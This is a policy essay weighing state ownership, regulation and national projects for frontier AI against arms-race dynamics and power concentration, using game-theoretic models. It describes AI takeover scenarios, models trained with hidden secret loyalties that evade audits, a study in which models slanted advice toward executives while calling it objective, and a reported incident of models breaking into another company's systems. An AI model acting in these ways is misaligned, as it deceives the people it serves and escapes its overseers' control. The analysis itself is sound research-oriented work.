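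The bill also includes rules meant to keep the commission independent. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, no more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. Members could not own AI shares and would have to publish their votes every quarter. This would give the public more say than it has now. The effect on technical control is less certain, because only one member would need experience with AI and the bill would not create the kind of testing body that Anthropic and OpenAI propose.

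Sanders's bill would bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete, which could undo much of the bill's benefit for safety. If a court applied this clause to a joint pause, the commission could ask one lab to stop but not all of them together, and the lab that stopped would lose business to the others. The American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that public directors with the same goals would coordinate anyway. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, so the bill would need an explicit exception for safety.

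### Owning and regulating at once

A government that owns part of a company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and a safety rule would cut its value by a tenth. A government that owned 5 percent of the lab would lose $5 billion, and one that owned half would lose $50 billion. If voters received a yearly payment from the fund, they would also notice the loss. Trump's pride in the Intel gain suggests that a rising share price can easily become a measure of a president's success.

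Before they proposed nationalizing failed companies, Nathan Sanders and Schneier argued in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that public shareholding would encourage the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it was unsuitable. They think AI billionaires accept the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they lose in shares. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute reaches the same conclusion from the right. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, he warns that a government cannot stay neutral if it owns the AI companies it buys from, taxes and investigates.

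A stake in only some companies would create another bias. If the government owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, it would profit from blocking an Anthropic model. Even an honest decision to block the model on safety grounds would look suspicious, and Anthropic could use that suspicion to fight the decision.

Trump's record does not yet show that shareholding makes a government more lenient, because he opposed AI regulation before the government owned any part of these labs. Norway is the main case both sides cite. Sanders and Schneier say its dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker reply that Norway's wealth fund presses the more than 7,000 companies it part-owns to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, and votes to limit executives' pay. But the fund invests only outside Norway, in companies that the Norwegian government mostly does not regulate.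 The fund's good conduct as a shareholder is therefore weak evidence of how the US government would treat an American lab that was paying American voters.

Supporters of public stakes have other replies. Avi-Yonah (2026) argues in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* that a stake created by Congress would be more transparent than one negotiated by the president and would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to supervise how the government votes its shares. They concede that a Trump administration might use board seats to enrich the president's family, but point out that companies already spend heavily to influence elections without any public stake. They would rather start with an imperfect arrangement and improve it, as Franklin Roosevelt did with the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender he inherited from Herbert Hoover.

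These safeguards would help against corruption, and Sanders's bill goes further by letting public directors sacrifice profit. But Congress would still have a conflict of interest, because it would both write the safety laws and spend the fund's income. A member who had promised voters housing or health care from AI dividends would have a reason to oppose a long pause, even if the commission were honest.

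Sanders and Schneier would separate the two aims. Taxes, for example on the energy data centres use, would raise the money, and a publicly built model would set a standard for private companies to match. Their example, the Swiss public model Apertus, is far more transparent than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but, as they admit, much less capable. A tax would reduce the conflict but not end it, because revenue would still grow with the number of data centres. A public model would give people an alternative to the frontier labs' models, but no power over what those labs build.

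Full public ownership could mean the government no longer has a share price to consider, so Schneier and Sanders can consistently criticise public shareholding and still favour national laboratories. The laboratories' managers would still want larger budgets and successful models, and American agencies have struggled in the past to both promote and regulate an industry. This conflict of interest would be greatest in Aschenbrenner's project, where the people who built the system, the officials who wanted to use it and any inspector who might stop it could all answer to the same president.

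## The case that governments would turn AI development into an arms race

Everyone in Aschenbrenner's project would share one goal, to build superintelligence before China does. Critics see that goal as the main danger of state involvement. A company that delays a model loses sales, which it can often win back, but a government that expects superintelligence to give its holder power over every rival will fear that a delay could end its independence. Almost any risk can look acceptable by comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

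Nobody can order two great powers to wait, and a government that wants to win the AI race has a reason not to use its power to block its own companies' models.

American politics gives this worry some support. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 the president said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But private ownership does not keep national rivalry out of AI development, because companies have also promoted the idea of a race. OpenAI, for example, opposed some copyright rules on the ground that they would hurt the United States in its contest with China. Profit can also still shape policy when the state is involved. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, even letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do.

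### What a case for racing has to assume

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define a state as racing if its main aim in frontier AI is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state will avoid rules that slow its own companies and will try to slow its rivals.

They find four assumptions behind the case for doing this:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
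- A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- National security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive advantage, and they doubt that a rival is bound to race. They do not dispute that AGI may be feasible soon, or that a hostile state with such an advantage would be a grave threat.

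They picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29, so it would need a long lead. Long leads are hard to keep because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs, steal the weights or sabotage the data centres. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and even a very clever AI system would need factories to build them.

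AI might speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months gave an enormous advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid acceleration would make the systems harder to control, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This is a good reason to fear the acceleration, but it does not show that nobody could keep control, so a decisive advantage remains possible.

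Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. He says the attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep them off computer networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race and still be too dangerous to invade. Rendall and colleagues think he is too quick to dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that it is hard to imagine.

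Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that states were not yet racing to AGI. They also argue that whether a state races depends partly on what its rivals decide. A government that announces a race gives other governments a reason to join, and so can start the race it assumed was already under way.

They sum up the argument in a table of payoffs for two states. On the view they oppose, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the state would gain a decisive advantage.

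Even with those changes, a state never does worse by racing. Holding back becomes the better response to a cautious rival only when the value of mutual restraint is raised from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The numbers only illustrate an order of preference, but changing them shows how much the conclusion depends on cooperation being possible. The table also doesn't reduce the payoff for racing alone to account for the risk that the state loses control of its AI.

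### Losing the race, starting a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for a country that races. The simplest is that it might lose. If American officials push China into a contest it had not planned to enter, they could bring about the Chinese victory they fear.

A race could also lead to war. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that is falling behind may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A rival's AI capabilities are harder to assess than its missile stockpile, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened.

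Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely such an attack is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily risky. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of tension. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A lead in AI could therefore provoke war even if a rival was wrong to think it decisive.

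Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could be safer, because states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Her argument requires the race to be open as well as fast. States seeking a military advantage have good reason to hide their progress, which would keep their rivals uncertain throughout the race.

The remaining danger is losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing a model is useful only if someone can stop development when the result is bad. A state in a race is reluctant to stop. Speed also leaves less time for research. If developers replace their models every six months instead of every twelve, safety researchers have half as long to study each one. Advocates of speed reply that more capable models make better research assistants, but researchers would have less time with those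 assistants too, and a race would draw people and computing power into making models stronger. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also takes time, however good the models are.

Aschenbrenner's answer was for the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use some of its lead to work on safety. According to Rendall and colleagues, he assumes that China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. His plan also depends on a government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

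### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main claims of people who want to race to build superintelligence, and argues that those claims count against racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

Suppose the United States starts a project on those assumptions. China keeps up if its spies can get into the project. Otherwise, China faces permanent defeat and has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres.

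Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid that danger, but each has a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but the enormous data centres would make that difficult. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and the Americans would have no lead to give them time for safety work.

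The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. A system able to defeat every other country's army could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Methods for controlling weaker systems are most likely to fail after such a leap, when researchers have had little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever commanded the system could overpower democratic institutions at home.

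The history of the atomic bomb gives the argument mixed support. The United States built the bomb first, yet the arms race that followed brought the country close to destruction. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a shorter version of the argument, cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war. But the United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme during the four years when only it had the bomb, which shows that a state can see a rival approaching a revolutionary weapon and still decide that war would be worse.

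Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government with great confidence in its engineers and its defences could accept their assumptions and still choose to race. Their argument is harder to dismiss for anyone less confident, because trying to get superintelligence first invites an attack if it would be decisive, and a country can survive coming second if it would not be.

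### Whether the argument counts against state control

All three papers criticise the goal of getting ahead in AI, but a government can control AI companies without pursuing that goal. A government that makes its companies wait for safety tests is doing the opposite of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it. They recommend compulsory testing, monitoring of dangerous capabilities and international agreements backed by penalties, all of which require state power. A government with no authority over its AI companies could not credibly promise a rival that those companies would stop.

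Governments can also prepare for advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow anyone down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster, for example by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces.

But a rival cannot see a government's goal, and may mistake a guarded safety programme for a weapons programme. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, argue that arms control is poorly suited to AI because its military and civilian uses are often identical and closely mixed. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal military and commercial secrets.

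Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. That is doubtful, since companies also build such data centres for commercial models. An inspector could find the chips and still not know whether they were training a commercial model or one meant to defeat an army.

A government's goals can also change. It might set up a secure national laboratory to work carefully, then order the lab to speed up after an election or an intelligence report about China. A regulator that can only test and block models has no model of its own to race with. The arms-race argument is therefore much stronger against a centralized project than against a regulator, and it remains a serious objection to the project even if its founders put safety first.

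### If a rival races anyway

The most serious reply is that those who show restraint will lose to those who don't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, as saying that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

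Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the reply in mathematical form. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates, because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when

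(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the expected harm to each country from the shared danger is less than 24, both accelerate. If it is more than 24, each accelerates only if it expects the other to. In the model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no risk by joining a race that has already begun. If a second racer makes catastrophe more likely, joining is less attractive than the model suggests.

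Katzke and Futerman use a hypothetical example to show how a rational state could choose to race. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower.

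But the 20 percent can change. If an agreement with inspections reduced it to 5 percent, the same reasoning would favour restraint. The United States would not need to be sure of China's good faith either. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in nine. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, the chance must be above one in three. A government that valued mutual restraint less would need to be more confident that its rival would hold back.

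Whether states have reason to race also depends on what they agree to do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. If winning is a gain of W and catastrophe a loss of D, a state has no reason to break the agreement once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

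That formula does not include the fear of losing, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not building superintelligence. That fear does affect the choice in Abraham and colleagues' model, where careful countries keep developing AI and one of them still finishes first. A state would therefore have less reason to cheat on an agreement not to build superintelligence than on one to build it carefully.

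Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung and two members of a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, go further and find that a state may do better to pause even if its rival is racing. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. By their formulas, if two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate technological uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 2.2 times as bad, each state should pause whatever the other does. With less uncertainty, these thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. In other cases, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it, much as the American Enterprise Institute fears. The leader accepts the risk of being overtaken because it is still likely to win and fears a catastrophe more.

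It is uncertain whether real governments fear a catastrophe that much. Roussel and colleagues think their fear is growing, and cite steps such as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the founding of national safety institutes. But Trump revoked that order in 2025, which is evidence against a steady trend.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is that committed, but a government could reasonably disagree. If it also thought the risk of catastrophe was small, their argument would not give it enough reason not to race.

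Instead of racing, governments could threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could allow more time for safety work but are undecided about the strategy. If a project became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way to carry out the threat, and a mistaken report about a data centre could start a war.

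Rendall and colleagues prefer that states share safety research, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar help could make AI safer even without a treaty, but states that kept racing would have little time to use it.

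## The case that state control concentrates too much power

Even with no foreign rival to race, a government that controls frontier AI could use it against its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman raised this danger only in passing, but for other critics it is the main objection. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks fear that a few people at the top of a state project could seize power permanently. Defenders of free markets fear a slower loss of liberty, as officials come to decide what AI companies build and what people can learn from their models.

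### What a single project would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one merged project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very powerful AI. They see three ways a merger would concentrate power.

A merged project would have no domestic competitor. It would hold the computing power and staff now spread across several companies, and few people outside it would have comparable expertise. Today, if OpenAI trained a model to slant its advice in OpenAI's favour, researchers at Anthropic would have the skill to detect this and a commercial reason to publicise it. Customers could then switch to another model.

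People outside the project would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies sell their best models because they would lose business if they didn't, but a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to let users do far more than anyone can now. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties without such systems would be much weaker relative to the project and the officials running it.

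Finally, the project would have closer ties to the executive. A president has limited time, and a single lab would get more of it than any one of five labs would. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less able to check each other. A company with competitors has to sell its models to survive. Rules could require a monopoly to sell its models or submit to oversight, but they would last only as long as the people in charge kept them.

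Hadshar and Davidson find it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They doubt a merger would do much to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, partly because of disputed judgments about racing and security. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they acknowledge is lower than many others' estimates, and they have not modelled how the risks compare.

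The comparison is between the merged project and companies that a government regulates, so the argument is compatible with weaker forms of state control, such as a regulator with no model of its own to use against the public.

Some people agree that a merger would be dangerous but think rising training costs make one inevitable, so it would be better to design a good project early. Hadshar and Davidson reply that higher costs mean fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If advanced AI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to build, two projects could split the revenue and each make $50 billion in profit. A government that wanted AI for national security could buy it through defence contracts.

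### Orders that nobody can refuse

Anyone who wants to overthrow a constitution has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out instructions, and both can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson and colleagues, explains how advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader with a large AI workforce might manage a project of that size with a small staff, and would not have to convince thousands of people that it was right.

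This could happen openly. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a head of state who insists that military and government AI systems obey him personally rather than the law. By the time he cancels an election, AI has replaced many of the officials who might have resisted, and the systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing. He would not need to automate the whole army. In several past coups, a few battalions succeeded by persuading other units not to intervene.

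A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. A model with one has been trained to advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. For example, a lab's chief executive might give one model such a loyalty and use it to help train the next, which would inherit it. If the government later bought that model for its military systems, the military would be using AI that secretly served the executive. A president could also have loyal officials in a state laboratory train a secret loyalty into its models. Lamerton and Roger built small test models with a narrow secret loyalty and found it hard to detect from outside (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would make secret loyalties easier to hide, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

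Models may also favour their superiors even when nobody has plotted to make them do so. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models as advisers inside a company. When a model reported to the chief executive, its recommendations shifted towards the executive's personal interests, although nobody had instructed it to do so, and it often presented them as objective business advice. Giving slanted business advice is very different from helping with a coup, but a model working for a president might show the same bias, and an honest government would then have to train it out.

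Davidson and colleagues also worry about exclusive access to the most powerful systems, which leaders could demand on security grounds. Aschenbrenner's guarded project would give them that access, and its measures against spies would also exclude most of the people who might raise an alarm.

AI developers could try to replace the lost protection by training models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic gives the order. A critic in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do. Whoever controls the training can also remove the instruction. Anthropic can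 do that now, and so could a government that took over the company.

Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such a coup. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Hadshar said in her interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. Her fear depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

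Voters could also lose power without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. If AI supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear, and elections might become too slow to influence events. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story in which the US government merges all AI development under a secret council. The company with the best models gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that the company wants, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. The company's executives make the decisions even though the government formally controls AI.

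Less advanced AI can also strengthen authoritarian rule. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different political regimes and found that the features that enable this do not depend neatly on the type of regime. They include centralized databases, links between civilian and military systems, and gaps in oversight. This is a reason not to assume that a democracy will use AI safely, but it does little to settle who should develop frontier models, since a government can buy a surveillance system from a private company.

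### Innovation and free speech

Adam Thierer, a critic of government intervention in technology, objects to measures much milder than a single project. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he rejects outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". He thinks all three assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

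Thierer sees the market as a way to discover which designs and companies will succeed. Nobody knows this in advance, so entrepreneurs should be free to experiment and customers free to choose. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to pick firms and technical approaches. Their task would be harder because AI is a general-purpose technology, and they would have to judge its uses in every industry at once. Companies would also put more effort into pleasing officials than customers.

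His main historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines' routes and fares. In the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it. Kahn concluded that the board was so used to protecting airlines from competition that the only effective remedy was to abolish it. This is good evidence against letting officials fix prices or choose which companies may compete, but not against safety testing, because the FAA continued to certify aircraft after the board closed.

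Thierer also argues that government direction would weaken the United States in its competition with other countries. This argument works mainly for people who already want AI to advance quickly, since someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome slower progress. It is also hard to reconcile with the fear of a coup, because a stagnant state laboratory would be unlikely to gain an overwhelming lead over the rest of the world, though it could still dominate at home if the government had shut down its competitors.

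His argument about free speech holds whether progress is fast or slow. Public shareholding would make the government part owner of companies that increasingly shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe", as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* puts it. Officials could press those companies to leave out facts or opinions they disliked. Thierer warns that the government could pressure AI companies over the content of their models in the same way it pressured US Steel through its golden share.

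Thierer also cites Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. Thierer says Carr threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and late-night hosts' comments about Trump. The commission does not own the broadcasters, so the example also suggests that regulators with the power to block AI models could make similar threats. Anthropic's proposal to limit blocking to four specific dangers would make such threats harder to carry out, especially if the regulator had to go to court. But an official could still pressure a company by delaying a decision or opening an investigation.

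Thierer would accept taxes and laws that apply to everyone. Such laws can deal with many ordinary harms, including fraud committed with AI, but not with catastrophes that no later penalty can undo.

### Unaccountable companies

Keeping the state out would leave the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns that one of them could threaten the government. The leading companies have been within a few months of one another, but a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The army and the police might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect the country, including from that company.

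Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but a closer race would leave each of them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to check that they complied, and without state power it could not force them to allow inspections.

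*The coup that arrived early*, a LessWrong post, says the warning about exclusive access applies to Glasswing, the coalition through which Anthropic shares its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The post accepts that the participants' intentions appear genuine, but a small group that the public did not choose still controls capabilities that Davidson and colleagues class as useful for a coup.

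These arguments support a state strong enough to inspect and restrain AI companies. Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and proposes confiscating them. That would put the models under the same command as the police and the army, the combination Hadshar and Davidson fear most.

### Takeover by AI or by people

80,000 Hours lists a serious objection to its own concern about concentrated power, which is that concentration could reduce other risks from AI. People who think AI takeover is likely give this objection more weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single careful project would cut the chance of AI takeover by a quarter, because fewer teams would be building dangerous systems, but would raise the chance of a small group seizing power from 2 to 5 percent. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad can treat them as separate and add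 their chances.

| Chance of AI takeover with several companies | Total risk with several companies | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 + 2 = 10% | 6 + 5 = 11% |
| 12% | 12 + 2 = 14% | 9 + 5 = 14% |
| 40% | 40 + 2 = 42% | 30 + 5 = 35% |

At 8 percent, which is consistent with Hadshar and Davidson's estimate, several companies are slightly safer. The two arrangements are equally risky at 12 percent, and above that the single project is safer. More generally, the single project is better when

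r × a > w × d.

Here a is the chance of AI takeover with several companies, r is the fraction of that risk the project would remove, and d is the amount it would add to the chance of human takeover. The weight w measures how bad human takeover is compared with AI takeover, so w is 1 if they are equally bad.

A high estimate of AI risk is not enough to justify a merger. If the project removed only a tenth of that risk, the break-even point would rise from 12 to 30 percent. If it removed none, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's view, no estimate of AI risk could justify it on these grounds. Someone who expects AI takeover still has to show that a merger would make it less likely, and critics of an arms race expect a merger to make it more likely.

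People also disagree about w. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. He argues that developers train models to be kind and honest, while evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness. He recognises that an AI system or person who seized power would not be typical. The AI system's training would have failed, but it might have learned decent values and failed only to accept human control. The person would probably be unusually ruthless, and perhaps vengeful or sadistic.

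Davidson also gives reasons to doubt that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. Most people value friendship and pleasure, so a dictator probably would too, whereas a future AI system's values are much harder to predict. Developers may also train future systems mainly on tasks that reward success rather than kindness. His description of current models as "really nice and ethical" looks less convincing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people on the site had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

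In the original example, someone who thought human takeover half as bad as AI takeover would favour the single project once the AI risk passed 6 percent, while someone who thought it twice as bad would favour it only once that risk passed 24 percent.

The calculation treats the two dangers as separate, but a coup could lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. If this added one percentage point to the chance of AI takeover under a single project, the break-even point would rise from 12 to 16 percent.

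## Whether fewer AI projects would mean less racing

The case for a single project depends on how much it would lower the chance of an AI takeover. One way it might do so is by ending the race between a country's own companies, though foreign rivals would remain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple mathematical model of such a race, and later researchers have extended the model.

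### How a rival limits the leader's safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

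A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − D. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

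s − D > s × (1 − e),

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can be as careful as D/e allows, but no more. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the result is

s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which describes the most careful outcome that can last. Less careful outcomes can also last, because a leader whose rival already takes few precautions has to cut its own to stay ahead.

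The enmity in the formula is how much the runner-up would mind the leader winning. If the runner-up would mind, the leader has to cut corners on safety, even if it would gladly see the runner-up win.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

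| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk. When all capabilities are public, they do so because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

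Reducing enmity between teams can lower the danger nearly as much as merging them. If all capabilities are public, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent, while halving the enmity among all five lowers it to 45 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

The most surprising result in the table is that knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. This would be a reason to worry about making companies publish what their models can do, though a company can report to officials without telling its competitors.

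Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace part of this result to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete and luck plays a part. A state's chance of winning is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99 percent if m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when small leads are not decisive, the race is safer if both states' capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, which outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. Decisive races are also usually more dangerous, whatever the states know.

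### A worked example of a merger

In an example with invented figures, a leading company has a domestic rival close behind it (D = 0.1, e = 0.4) and a foreign rival further back (D = 0.3, e = 0.9). Armstrong and colleagues use the same enmity for all teams but note that it could differ between them. The foreign rival's enmity is higher here because governments often care about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so an opponent's progress reduces it.

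The home rival would overtake the leader if the leader's safety rose above 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the foreign rival would do so above 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. To stay ahead of both, the leader has to keep its safety at or below 0.25.

| Arrangement | Home rival's limit | Foreign rival's limit | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
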